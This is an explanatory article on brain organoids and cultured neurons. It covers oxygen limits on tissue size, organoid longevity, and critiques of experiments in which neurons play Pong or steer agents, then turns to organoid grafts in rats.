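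Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, set off these waves immediately. The researchers then altered a protein called Nav1.7, which sensory neurons need to signal pain normally. A variant that causes extreme pain in people made the waves more frequent. People who lack the protein cannot feel pain, and when the researchers disabled it in the assembloid, the sensory neurons still fired but the rest of the chain no longer responded in sync. The assembloid had therefore reproduced some of the pathway's function as well as its cell types.

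Pașca says the assembloid doesn't feel pain, because it lacks the other brain regions that make pain unpleasant. This is an inference from how pain works in people, but a reasonable one, since the assembloid contains only the pathway that delivers the signal.

The assembloid has nearly 4 million cells, while an adult brain has about 170 billion, including 86 billion neurons. Even if every cell in the assembloid were a neuron, the brain would have more than 21,000 times as many. Pașca compares the assembloid's stage of development to that of an early fetus.

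### How oxygen limits size

Letting the tissue grow is the most obvious way to close that gap, but the middle soon runs out of oxygen. In a brain, blood vessels bring oxygen close to every cell. An organoid has no working blood supply, so oxygen has to diffuse in from the surrounding fluid, and the outer cells use it up before it reaches the middle.

We can calculate how large a ball of tissue can get before its centre runs out of oxygen. Suppose each cubic metre of tissue uses M moles of oxygen a second (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules). A smaller ball of radius r inside it, with the same centre, then uses M × (4/3)πr³ moles a second. All of that oxygen has to enter through the smaller ball's surface, which has an area of 4πr². Dividing the oxygen used by the area gives Mr/3, the number of moles that must pass through each square metre of that surface every second.

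Oxygen diffuses at a rate equal to the diffusion coefficient, D, multiplied by how steeply the concentration falls. At radius r the concentration must therefore fall with a slope of Mr/3D. Adding up this fall from the surface of the whole ball, at radius R, to the centre gives MR²/6D. Oxygen reaches the centre only if this is no larger than C, the concentration at the surface. The largest ball without a dead core therefore has a radius of

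R = √(6DC/M)

*Allometric Scaling of physiologically-relevant organoids* gives values for the calculation. D is 1.07 × 10⁻⁹ square metres a second and C is 0.2 moles per cubic metre. A human stem cell uses at most 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁷ moles of oxygen a second, and tissue in the body has about 5.14 × 10¹⁴ cells per cubic metre. Multiplying the last two gives an M of 0.0141 moles per cubic metre a second, which makes R about 0.30 millimetres. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

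| Tissue | M (moles per cubic metre per second) | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| Cells as dense as in the body | 0.0141 | 0.30 mm |
| Cells as dense as in organoids, about half that | 0.0069 | 0.43 mm |
| Organoid density, each cell using a quarter as much oxygen | 0.0017 | 0.86 mm |

The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of consumption, so cutting consumption to a quarter only doubles the radius. A ball with a radius of 0.43 millimetres holds about 84,000 cells at organoid density, far fewer than the million or so in each of Pașca's organoids.

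These figures are rough. Cells need some oxygen left around them, and if they need at least 0.04 moles per cubic metre, the first radius falls to 0.27 millimetres. But cells use less oxygen as it becomes scarce, which would let it travel further than the formula predicts. The biggest uncertainty is the consumption rate, since the figure for stem cells may not suit adult cortex. McMurtrey gives a range of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ moles a second per neuron, so a ball of busy neurons at the same density could have a much smaller maximum radius.

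Other work gives similar sizes. A model in *Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue* predicts a maximum diameter just under 0.6 millimetres at the oxygen level of an ordinary incubator. Raising the oxygen fivefold, to the most the fluid can hold, increases this only to about 1.3 millimetres. *A method for estimating the oxygen consumption rate in multicellular tumour spheroids* derived a limiting radius of 0.233 millimetres for balls of tumour cells from the measured sizes of their dead and living regions. These measurements suggest the formula describes real tissue reasonably well, although tumour cells are not neurons.

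Many organoids nevertheless reach 3 or 4 millimetres across. *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) explains that only cells within about 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the surface get enough oxygen. The rest is dead tissue, fluid-filled cavities and less active cells. McMurtrey showed that an organoid can grow larger if the cells that use the most oxygen move to an outer layer, as they do in the early brain. Sparse tissue can also be larger, and he calculated that a ball with about 1/300 as many cells per cubic metre as the organoids in the table could reach roughly 4 millimetres across.

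Low oxygen also harms cells that survive it. Vijakumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which organoids returned to normal oxygen after a shortage. The cells started dividing again, but the supply of mature neurons didn't recover. The researchers also report that organoids often have many deep-layer cortical neurons, which form early, but lack the more complex upper layers, which form later. A shortage of oxygen can therefore affect the tissue's organisation as well as its size.

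### Ways of getting oxygen in

Stirring the fluid is the simplest remedy. *Cerebral Organoids* describes stirred organoids 5 or 6 millimetres across with almost no dead tissue. Vijakumaran and colleagues are less optimistic, because stirring renews the oxygen at the surface but doesn't help it move through dense tissue. Stirring keeps C high in the formula but doesn't change D or M.

Slicing has better evidence. Researchers cut an organoid into slices 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres thick and rest them on a porous membrane, with air above and nutrient fluid below. For a flat slice that receives oxygen from both sides, the formula for maximum thickness becomes 2√(2DC/M), which gives 0.50 millimetres at organoid density, so the slices are about the right thickness.

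*Human 3D brain organoids* reports that when one group sliced cortical organoids at 45 days old, fewer cells died and the tissue later formed both deep and upper-layer neurons. Vijakumaran and colleagues describe other slices that stayed healthy for eight to ten months and grew long bundles of axons. But cutting damages some of the neurons' fibres, and a slice loses the organoid's three-dimensional shape.

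In principle, slices could solve the size problem without blood vessels. At organoid density, a sheet half a millimetre thick with as many cells as a human brain would cover about 1.35 square metres, roughly the top of a large desk. But it would be a poor substitute for a brain because it would lack the folded shape and long internal fibres that keep distant regions in close contact.

Thicker tissue needs channels that carry fluid through it. Some laboratories grow organoids in small devices that pump fluid past them, which reduces oxygen shortage but doesn't eliminate it in larger tissue. Others have produced networks resembling blood vessels inside organoids. Vijakumaran and colleagues report that these networks have improved maturation and reduced oxygen shortage, but that the methods are complex and vary between laboratories. The vessels are also of little use unless fluid flows through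 them. Grafting the tissue into an animal can provide a real blood supply, but the tissue is then no longer a separate piece.

### Growing older

Human brains develop slowly, and so do organoids made from human cells. According to *Old enough to be a model?*, most recipes produce cells that resemble those of a fetus in the second trimester. More exact estimates depend on how researchers measure age. *Opportunities and challenges in studying non-coding RNAs using neural organoid models* cites one comparison in which three-month-old organoids resembled fetal cortex about 11 weeks after conception, and another in which slightly younger organoids resembled it at 19 to 24 weeks.

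In August 2026, Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard reported that it had kept organoids alive for more than five years, beating the previous record of 694 days. According to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*, each was about the size of a peppercorn and had more than a million cells. The organoids' biological age, estimated from chemical tags that accumulate on DNA at a predictable rate, matched their time in culture. After about a year, the cells began to show features that normally appear only after birth.

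The cells seem to retain a record of how long they have been developing. In an experiment described in The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*, Arlotta's team mixed immature cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones. The older cells skipped the early steps and within two weeks produced types of neuron that normally take two months to appear. Researchers might eventually use this to shorten the wait.

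However, a five-year-old organoid is very different from a five-year-old child's brain. The organoids' neurons began to lose their characteristic signals at about one year and kept losing them with age. Arlotta's team therefore grew a new set in a fluid that is closer in composition to the brain's own and helps neurons fire. At one year, every organoid in this fluid produced strong bursts of activity, while none in the ordinary fluid did. The team recorded this activity for two years, so the evidence for healthy, active neurons covers much less than five years.

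Most of the evidence for normal ageing also comes from DNA tags and gene activity. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher at the University of California, San Diego, points out that gene activity doesn't always show which proteins a cell makes. Some of the changes over time are harmful. In *Klotho inhibits neuronal senescence in human brain organoids*, the number of cells with signs of senescence, a worn-out state in which cells stop dividing, rose sharply by the tenth week.

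### Keeping tissue alive on a chip

Arlotta's organoids lived in an isolated incubator with people dedicated to their care. FinalSpark's cultures, by contrast, last only weeks, though this probably isn't a fixed biological limit. Vijakumaran and colleagues describe a porous electrode device on which researchers recorded for at least eight weeks from neural tissue that was already about a year and a half old.

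Engineers at Princeton kept a network of neurons going for longer by building the electronics into it. They made a three-dimensional mesh of microscopic wires and electrodes with a thin, flexible coating, and let neurons grow through it. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Build a Living AI Device Using Real Brain Cells* (2026) reports that the network had about 70,000 neurons and that the researchers followed it for more than six months. During that time they strengthened and weakened connections and used the network to distinguish simple patterns of electrical pulses.

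Most other devices touch only the outside of the tissue, so they miss activity in the middle. The mesh reaches the inside, but it has only dozens of electrodes, roughly one for every thousand neurons. It improves communication with the tissue, but it doesn't supply blood or arrange the neurons as they are in a brain.

### What more tissue would not fix

Supplying oxygen to tissue and keeping it alive on a chip are mainly problems of scale, which better pumps, thinner slices and more careful maintenance could largely solve. Other barriers would remain even if a laboratory could keep any amount of tissue alive.

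Organoids usually have few or no cells that line blood vessels, and few microglia, the brain's immune cells, which also help remove unneeded synapses. *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* reports that cells resembling microglia sometimes appear after long culture. Researchers can also grow microglia separately and add them, which corrects the mix of cells but doesn't by itself rearrange the neurons.

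That arrangement is the harder problem. An embryo has signalling centres in particular places, and cells develop differently depending on their distance from them. An organoid floating in a dish receives the researcher's signals from all sides, so it has no reliable front or back. The human cortex has six layers, each with its own typical connections. *Brain organoids survive and mature for over 5 years years*, from UMC Utrecht, where one of the study's leaders now works, lists layering and blood vessels as still incomplete in organoids.

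Assembloids let a researcher decide which regions sit next to each other. Pașca is optimistic about this approach because he has found that cells from neighbouring organoids connect in useful ways, even though nobody knows the details. *Organizers in a dish* argues, however, that joining ready-made regions probably disrupts the chemical gradients between them, along with the boundaries and intermediate areas that would normally develop. Both positions can be right, because Pașca's pathway needed only three junctions. A brain has many regions connected in several directions, and nobody has shown that self-organisation will produce that.

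Printing offers more control over the starting layout because a printer can place different cells in chosen positions. The cells would still have to form the right synapses by themselves, and a thick block of printed tissue would run short of oxygen, as an organoid does.

Variation between batches makes any of these designs harder to repeat. Arlotta's laboratory has largely solved one part of this problem, and NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) credits it with producing organoids with a consistent mix of cells. But two organoids can have the same mix of cells and different wiring, so someone building a machine might have to work out how to communicate with each piece of tissue separately.

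Growing organoids for longer partly addresses their slow maturation, but it doesn't give them the sensory input that a developing brain receives. The researchers who grew the five-year organoids want to find out whether stimulation, such as light, would help them mature further.

Adding more of the same tissue would not solve these problems. It would take about 42,500 copies of Pașca's assembloid to match the number of cells in a human brain, and the result would be 42,500 short pain pathways without any of the brain regions that make pain unpleasant.

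## Experiments that connect cultured neurons to a task

Even a flat layer of neurons can play a simple game if software converts the state of the game into electrical pulses and the neurons' spikes into moves. Researchers want to know whether the neurons then change in a way that improves the score. This is hard to establish because the software performs both conversions and can improve the score by itself.

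### The loop as a formula

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe these systems with a formula:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is a fact about the task (such as which side the food is on), e is the encoder, b is the neurons' response, d is the decoder, and y is the resulting action. Feedback is further stimulation that depends on how the action turned out. It can change b, so the same input may lead to a different action next time.

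If engineers keep e and d fixed during the task, any genuine improvement must come from b. If they adjust e or d, the improvement could come from the software, the tissue or both.

### Robots driven by rat neurons

In the first of these experiments, in 2001, Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and colleagues connected cultured rat neurons to a simulated animal. Potter's group later used a real robot. Software sorted the culture's activity into recurring patterns and assigned a movement to each one. Each movement changed what the animal or robot sensed, and this determined how the neurons were stimulated next. The work showed that living neurons could drive a machine, but not that they had learned to, because the software would have turned their activity into movement even if the neurons had never changed.

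That same year, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom looked for learning in cultured neurons without using a robot. In *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons*, they stimulated a culture repeatedly and stopped as soon as a chosen electrode recorded the response they wanted. Over many repetitions, the response tended to come sooner. The software's rule stayed the same, so the faster response was better evidence of a change in the tissue.

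### DishBrain and Pong

The Pong experiment used a system called DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues put about 800,000 mouse cells or about a million human cells on each chip (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Science in Public's press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, gives only the 800,000 figure.

Eight electrodes carried information about the ball. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, indicated how close it was. Elsewhere on the chip, activity in one region moved the paddle up and activity in another moved it down. The researchers used the same layout for every culture, so the neurons had to adapt to it.

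After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle, which Seth also uses. They reasoned that neurons should change their activity to avoid input they can't predict.

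According to Scientific American, the cells responded to electrical signals, not to anything on a screen. The researchers turned the signals into a picture of the game for people to watch. The NESS (2022), a sceptical blog, concludes that Pong is essentially a metaphor and that hundreds of other pictures would have fitted the same signals. That is a good reason not to imagine the culture seeing a ball, but it doesn't count against the learning, which is a change in how the neurons respond.

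### How large was the effect?

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last 15. They recorded 239 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 11 human ones, and 160 control sessions. The controls were chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, and simulated paddles that moved at random. Only the playing cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they were outperforming all the controls. Kidney cells, which don't fire, also showed no learning.

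We can estimate the size of the improvement from the paper's t value, which was 10.44 over 138 sessions for the human cultures. Dividing this by the square root of 138 gives 0.89, so the average gain was about 0.89 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions. The figure for mouse cultures is about 0.61. Researchers would usually call these medium to large effects, but they describe how consistent the gain was, and a consistent gain can still be a small number of extra hits.

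The human cultures also started out playing worse than the chips without cells, so part of their gain was catching up. All 239 sessions came from 20 cultures, so they weren't independent tests. The paper's p-values, some below one in a billion billion, make the result look more certain than it is.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, compared types of feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses. A second group received four seconds of silence after a miss instead of the random pulses, and the ball then restarted. For a third group, the ball bounced and carried on after a miss. Only the first group improved significantly during sessions, although the group given silence ended up with longer rallies than the group without feedback.

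Feedback therefore mattered, but it's less clear that unpredictability was the reason. The pulses after a hit and after a miss also differed in rate and duration. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that fast stimulation can strengthen synapses, so the burst after a hit might have stabilised the connections that produced it. They also measured the entropy of the neurons' firing, roughly how varied it was, as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but it was even higher after silence, which produced no significant improvement. They call these results supportive but not conclusive.

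No cultures in the experiment received the same pulses at times unrelated to their own play. Such a control group would show how much of the change came from stimulation alone, and the paper suggests something similar for future work. The learning also didn't clearly last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues wrote that their neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feeling. But the paper's title used "sentience" without the definition, and Medical Xpress (2022) opened its report by repeating the claim of sentient behaviour.

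Thirty researchers responded in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which argued that the widespread negative reaction among scientists was legitimate. They questioned the original paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons could display intelligent and sentient behaviour. They also said the paper oversold the work and left out earlier research.

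Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a weaker sense than usual. They had wanted it to be a technical term, like "surprise", which names a mathematical quantity in work on the free energy principle. They noted that other researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries. They accepted that their introduction had omitted some of the earlier work.

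The critics have the better argument about the word "sentient". By the paper's definition, a thermostat that learns when a family gets up might be sentient, since it responds to the temperature and adapts. DishBrain may be sentient in that sense, but that wouldn't mean it can feel pain. According to Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, the word caused a stir because of its ordinary meaning, which the team had not intended. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022), described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

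Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) make a different criticism in *Playing Brains*. They argue that, on the assumptions of DishBrain's own creators, its design might risk causing artificial suffering. The training is supposed to work because the culture avoids unpredictable input, which the researchers supply after every miss. If avoiding the input involved disliking it, each miss would be unpleasant. But a system can avoid a state without disliking it, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room from getting cold. DishBrain provides no evidence that the culture disliked the input.

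### The CL1 and the search for food

Cortical Labs later developed the CL1, which keeps a culture alive while it is in use. Researchers can use CL1s in Melbourne over the internet. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit typically draws about 23 watts, most of it presumably for the equipment rather than the neurons.

Researchers at Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute used the CL1 for the largest search so far for ways of communicating with cultured neurons. They tested 26 cultures and recorded more than 4,000 hours of activity. Independent replication would be especially valuable because Cortical Labs sells the device.

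The neurons controlled a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it scored points by reaching food that gave off a simulated odour. The input x was −1 if the odour was strongest to the left, 0 if it was strongest straight ahead, and 1 if it was strongest to the right or behind.

The encoder converted this value into a stimulation rate on an even scale between a minimum and a maximum. On a scale of 4 to 60 pulses a second, food to the left produced 4, food ahead 32 and food to the right 60. In the later experiments, the encoder sent the pulses to the centre of the chip. The decoder counted spikes in three outer regions, one for each action, and chose the region with the most activity relative to its normal level. As in DishBrain, the culture received regular bursts after a good move and random pulses after a bad one.

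The researchers varied the minimum and maximum rates, the strength and width of the pulses, and two settings that controlled the speed of the game, which gave 1,296 combinations. They tried every combination in short games, kept the best 64, and tested each four times on other cultures. Twelve consistently did better than the baselines. Every setting stayed fixed during a game, so the software couldn't learn while the culture was playing.

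By the end of five short episodes, the best cultures chose the action that matched the odour more often. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in each episode. Random choices would be correct about 33% of the time.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of settings | 39 | 33 | 36 | 39 | 53 |
| Top 10% of settings | 35 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| Bottom 1% of settings | 21 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
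| Chips without cells | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better moments to go forward. When the researchers reanalysed the recordings with the left and right actions swapped, about two-thirds of the upward trend remained. The cultures therefore showed much less evidence of learning which way to turn. The food also appeared in the same places in the same order in every episode, so a habit that suited that sequence could have helped.

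### Did the neurons beat artificial intelligence?

Zhou and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, artificial neural networks that learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring. With the same number of interactions, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the networks in one long episode and 1.25 times as much over five short ones. The networks needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' scores.

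The study compared neurons with one kind of program, on a task that didn't suit it. A deep Q-network can handle complicated inputs, but a complete strategy here needs only three rules: turn left for −1, go forward for 0 and turn right for 1. A much simpler program could learn this by keeping a table of nine numbers, one for each combination of input and action. The researchers deliberately left out such methods because they thought them too simple to capture how biological or artificial neural networks learn. That makes sense if the aim is to compare two complex learners, but it means the study can't show that neurons learn this task faster than silicon in general.

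The networks in the experiment had only eight hidden units and learned from each experience once. Deep Q-networks usually store experiences and reuse them many times, which wouldn't have required more interactions with the game.

### Choosing 12 settings out of 1,296

Picking the best few of many results can make luck look like skill. Suppose 1,296 people each toss a coin ten times. We would expect about 14 of them to get at least nine heads. If those 14 each tossed ten more times, we would expect them to average five heads.

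Zhou and colleagues retested their 64 shortlisted settings on different cultures in later sessions and report that learning reappeared. This is good evidence that the first-round results were not all luck. But they then chose the final 12 using the second-round results and did not run a third round. The top 1% in the table were also chosen by their scores in the same games that the table describes, so they would probably perform worse in new games.

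Selection explains the high scores better than it explains the improvement. Lucky moves should be as common in the first episode as in the last, so choosing settings by their total score shouldn't produce an upward trend on average. This makes the trend more interesting than the high scores, but in the top 1% nearly all of the improvement comes from the final episode, and with so few games a single good episode could make a big difference. The rise in the top 10% is much smaller, but more convincing because it is more gradual.

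One of the study's controls cannot show whether the 53% score from the top settings was due to luck. The researchers took the recordings from those settings, reassigned the three regions to the wrong actions, and found that performance fell to about chance. However, there are six ways to assign three actions to three regions, and at every step exactly two of them make the chosen region correct, so the six scores must average 33.3%. Because the correct assignment scored 53%, the other five had to average about 29%, which is what the researchers found.

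The chips without cells are a more independent control, but they are easy to outperform because they did far worse than random choice. Like the DishBrain study, this one had no group of living cultures that received the same pulses regardless of what they did.

The comparison with deep Q-networks was fairer in one respect, because Zhou and colleagues also tuned the networks, testing about 9,500 combinations of settings, and selected the same top percentage of each group. But selecting the top performers favors the group whose results vary more by chance, and living cultures probably vary more than small programs.

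The study probably shows some real learning, but the true effect is likely smaller than the headline figures. A better test would fix the 12 settings in advance, try them on new cultures and report every game.

### When software does the recognising

In other experiments, a trained program interprets the tissue's response. The program can identify the input even if the neurons have learned nothing, as long as different inputs reliably produce different activity. This is the idea behind reservoir computing, in which engineers send an input through a complicated system and train only a simple program to read the result.

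*Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (2023), by Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues, describes Brainoware, a system that uses a human brain organoid. The researchers turned recordings of people saying vowels into pulses that stimulated the organoid, and a program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's activity. They also reported that repeated stimulation changed the organoid's connections, so the tissue may have learned something too.

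New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* describes a Bristol study from October 2026 in which a touch sensor scanned Braille letters and a fixed procedure turned the measurements into pulses. The pulses went to organoids with about 10,000 cells each, and a conventional machine-learning program tried to identify the letter from the response. The program was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% of the time with three.

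The organoids had no training in Braille. They only had to respond differently to different letters, and the program learned to match those responses to the letters. The higher score with three organoids doesn't show that they cooperated, because three noisy recordings give a program more information than one. It would also help to know how accurately the same program could identify letters from the sensor's measurements alone. If it could do so almost perfectly, the tissue was losing information that the sensor had captured.

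In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) at Dresden shrank handwritten zeros and ones to 16 pixels and sent them as pulses to a single CL1 culture. They first trained a program to recognise the culture's responses, then left the program unchanged and began giving the culture feedback.

In the best case, accuracy rose from 91.9% before feedback to 95.6% with it, so nearly all of the performance existed before the culture could have learned anything from feedback. Accuracy fell once feedback began for the other four ways of encoding and decoding the digits, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1%. The successful method also had 55 sessions to produce its best result, while the others had between one and seven. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

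This is useful independent work on the CL1, and the researchers state clearly that it describes one culture. The work provides weak evidence of learning and suggests that feedback can easily disrupt the responses it is supposed to improve.

### Balancing a pole, playing Doom and steering a dog

In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), Ash Robbins and colleagues gave mouse organoids a classic control problem. The organoid's activity pushed a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright. When the pole fell, the organoid received training pulses. A learning program chose which neurons to stimulate, based on how well its earlier choices had worked.

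Most organoids did better with these pulses than with randomly chosen ones or none. The random pulses provide a stronger control than DishBrain had, because organoids receiving them also got training stimulation. The result suggests that well-chosen stimulation can change how the tissue performs. But the program was also learning which pulses helped, and the organoid could not choose its training pulses on its own.

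In 2026 Cortical Labs also demonstrated neurons on a CL1 controlling a character in the shooting game Doom. The neurons' task may not have been much more complicated than in Pong, even though Doom is a much more complicated game. The CL1's few dozen electrodes can't carry the full image of the game, so software has to reduce it to a few signals before it reaches the culture. The neurons might then face a task as simple as turning towards whichever side has more stimulation.

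Finding out what the neurons contributed would take two comparisons. One would keep the software fixed and check whether the culture's performance still improves. The other would replace the culture's spikes with random or recorded ones while the software continues to learn. If the score rises just as much with these substitutes, the neurons aren't necessary for the improvement. Without comparisons like these, a video of the game shows that the interface works, but not that the neurons learned.

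New Atlas describes another Cortical Labs demonstration, in which the firing rate of cultured neurons directed a robot dog around a small space. Here too, the neurons can influence a machine's movements without learning where it should go. Brett Kagan, who runs the company, says that robots already walk and run well and that the harder problem is deciding where and when to act. A robot dog that changed its route because of what had happened earlier would be a step towards solving that problem.

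### Learning and experience

The grid-world study gives a good reason not to treat learning as a sign of experience. A deep Q-network with eight hidden units learned the same task, only more slowly. If learning the task is evidence that the culture feels something, it should also be evidence that the network does. Someone who accepts this only for the culture must think living neurons matter for some other reason. That may be true, but then the experiment adds little to the argument, because the neurons were alive before they learned anything.

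If a culture failed to learn, that wouldn't show it lacked experience either. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories of events but can still enjoy a meal or feel a toothache.

Schottlender and colleagues call the burst after a correct answer a reward and the slow pulses after a mistake a punishment. These names can also be misleading, because they describe what the engineers want the pulses to do. A reward for an animal is usually something like food, which the animal needs and may enjoy. The pulses drive the cultured neurons directly and could reshape their connections without anything feeling good or bad.

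The "food" in the grid does not keep the cells alive. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a person or a pump supplied fresh nutrient fluid however well the cultures played. If Seth is right that feeling comes from a living system's efforts to keep itself going, success at this game should not make the neurons feel anything. An experimenter could make the nutrient supply depend on the score, but the culture would also need a way to sense and regulate its own condition.

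These experiments are more useful for studying how tissue reorganises itself. Kagan and colleagues found that activity in the sensory and motor regions was more closely linked during play than at rest. Zhou and colleagues found that in successful games, activity began near the stimulating electrodes and had spread across more of the chip by the fifth episode. Global workspace theory requires information to reach many specialised processes that can use it. That spread might therefore interest someone who accepts the theory, but neither study looked for such processes. The three regions that Zhou and colleagues call forward, left and right differ only in what the decoder does with their spikes.

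## Grafting brain tissue into living animals and people

Tissue grafted into a brain can use the host's neurons to receive signals from the eyes and skin and send signals to the muscles, whereas a culture on a chip needs software to give its spikes any effect. The host also supplies blood, so a graft can avoid the oxygen shortage that limits an organoid in a dish. *Brain Organoid Transplantation* (Shen and Kokaia, 2025) reviewed 24 studies that put human brain organoids into the brains of living animals. The first such report appeared in 2018.

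### Human tissue in newborn rats

One of the most detailed studies comes from Pașca's laboratory, which also built the pain-pathway assembloid. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022), in *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, grew human cortical organoids for 30 to 60 days, then injected each one into the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The rats were 3 to 7 days old, an age at which fibres from the thalamus and from other parts of the cortex are still growing into this area, so the human neurons had a chance to receive some of them. The rats had weakened immune systems, which made rejection less likely.

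About two months later, brain scans showed a graft in 81% of 72 animals, and 87% of those grafts were in the cortex. In rats scanned repeatedly, the grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months, roughly doubling in width. Rat blood vessels grew into the human tissue, and so did rat microglia, which organoids usually lack.

The researchers compared the grafted neurons with neurons from the same batch that had stayed in the dish. At eight months, the grafted neurons had cell bodies 1.5 times as wide. Their dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, were six times as long in total. These measurements come from only six grafted neurons and eight from the dish, but electrical recordings from a larger number are consistent with them. The grafted neurons could fire faster and received more signals from other neurons.

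Some features of human neurons appeared only in the living brain. The team also grafted organoids made from the cells of three people with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic condition that affects brain development. Their neurons' dendrites branched abnormally in the rats, but not in the dish at a similar age.

The grafts still fell well short of normal cortex. They contained the types of neuron found in different cortical layers, but these neurons had not formed visible layers. After seven to eight months, the grafts' overall gene activity most closely resembled that of a human brain late in fetal development. The grafts also lacked inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons. That may be why they kept producing bursts of activity about half a second long, separated by about two seconds of silence. However, developing cortex normally produces rhythmic activity too.

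### Human neurons that respond to whiskers

To find out whether the rat's senses reached the graft, the researchers had to know which neurons were human. They gave the human cells a gene for a protein that makes neurons fire in blue light. They counted a neuron as human if it fired within 10 milliseconds of a blue flash on at least 70% of trials.

They then moved the whiskers of anaesthetised rats. About 54% of the neurons they had identified in this way fired more often, but that was only 13 neurons in three rats. The response was also slow, peaking about 650 milliseconds after the whiskers began to move. This may be because the whisker signal set off one of the graft's long bursts. Slow connections probably weren't the cause, since human neurons in brain slices responded quickly when the researchers stimulated nearby rat fibres.

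People have no whiskers like a rat's and no area of cortex devoted to them. The human neurons responded to whisker movements because of where they were and what they connected to. If such a graft contributed anything to the rat's experience, it might well have contributed to an ordinary rat sensation.

### Teaching a rat to use activity in human cells

Signals also travelled from the graft to the rat. Human fibres spread into many parts of the rat's brain, and when the researchers activated them with light in brain slices, rat neurons responded after about 7 milliseconds. The team then tested whether a rat could use this activity.

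Nine rats had grafts containing the light-sensitive protein, and an optical fibre that shone light into the human tissue. The rats were thirsty and had already learned to lick a spout for water. Each time a rat poked its nose into a port, the fibre delivered five seconds of either blue or red light. Licking earned water only during blue light. On the first day the rats licked about equally during both colours, but by day 15 they licked more during blue.

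The researchers scored each rat by subtracting its licks during red light from its licks during blue light and dividing by the total. A rat that licked 60 times during blue and 40 times during red would score 0.2. A rat counted as having learned if it scored above 0.2 on at least two days in a row. Of the rats with light-sensitive grafts, 89% met this standard, compared with none of the nine control rats. The controls' grafts received the same light, but their human cells carried only a fluorescent marker, so the successful rats must have been using the activity of the human neurons and not the light itself.

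The rats already wanted water and knew how to get it, and they learned to use activity in the human cells as a cue to lick. Revah and colleagues accurately describe this as human cells driving reward-seeking behaviour, but that description could give the impression that the graft made the rats want something.

The rats may have felt something when the light came on, perhaps a touch, since the graft was in touch cortex. But unlike the blind patient with electrodes in the visual cortex, a rat can't report what it feels, and animals may be able to learn from a signal without experiencing it.

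### Grafts that respond to light

Other laboratories have placed organoids in or near the visual cortex of adult animals, whose brains form fewer new connections that a graft could join. Jgamadze, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Structural and functional integration of human forebrain organoids*, removed the full thickness of the cortex from part of the visual area in rats and put an organoid in the hole. With their main cell line, 82.1% of the grafts survived. The team used a virus that spreads between connected neurons to trace a path from the rat's retina, through several synapses, to the human tissue.

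Some of the human neurons responded when the rat saw something, and some responded more to lines at one angle than at others. Neurons in normal visual cortex do this too, which helps the brain detect edges. The graft may not have produced this selectivity itself, though, because the human neurons could have received signals from rat neurons that already had it. The organoids also lost their rudimentary layers after the operation, which makes it less likely that they were processing the image as normal cortex would.

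In *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice* (2022), Wilson, Thunemann and colleagues placed organoids beside the visual cortex of adult mice and covered the area with 16 transparent electrodes. When a light flashed, the voltage over the visual cortex peaked after 36 milliseconds. The voltage over the organoid peaked 5.7 milliseconds later and was about a quarter as large.

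Electrodes over the organoid could have been picking up activity from the mouse's cortex, because voltages spread through wet tissue, so Wilson and colleagues removed the signal components that all the electrodes shared. They found that rapid spiking, which an electrode detects only from neurons within about 0.2 millimetres, also increased over the organoid. Together with the delay, this is good evidence that the human neurons were responding, although some of these results come from only three animals.

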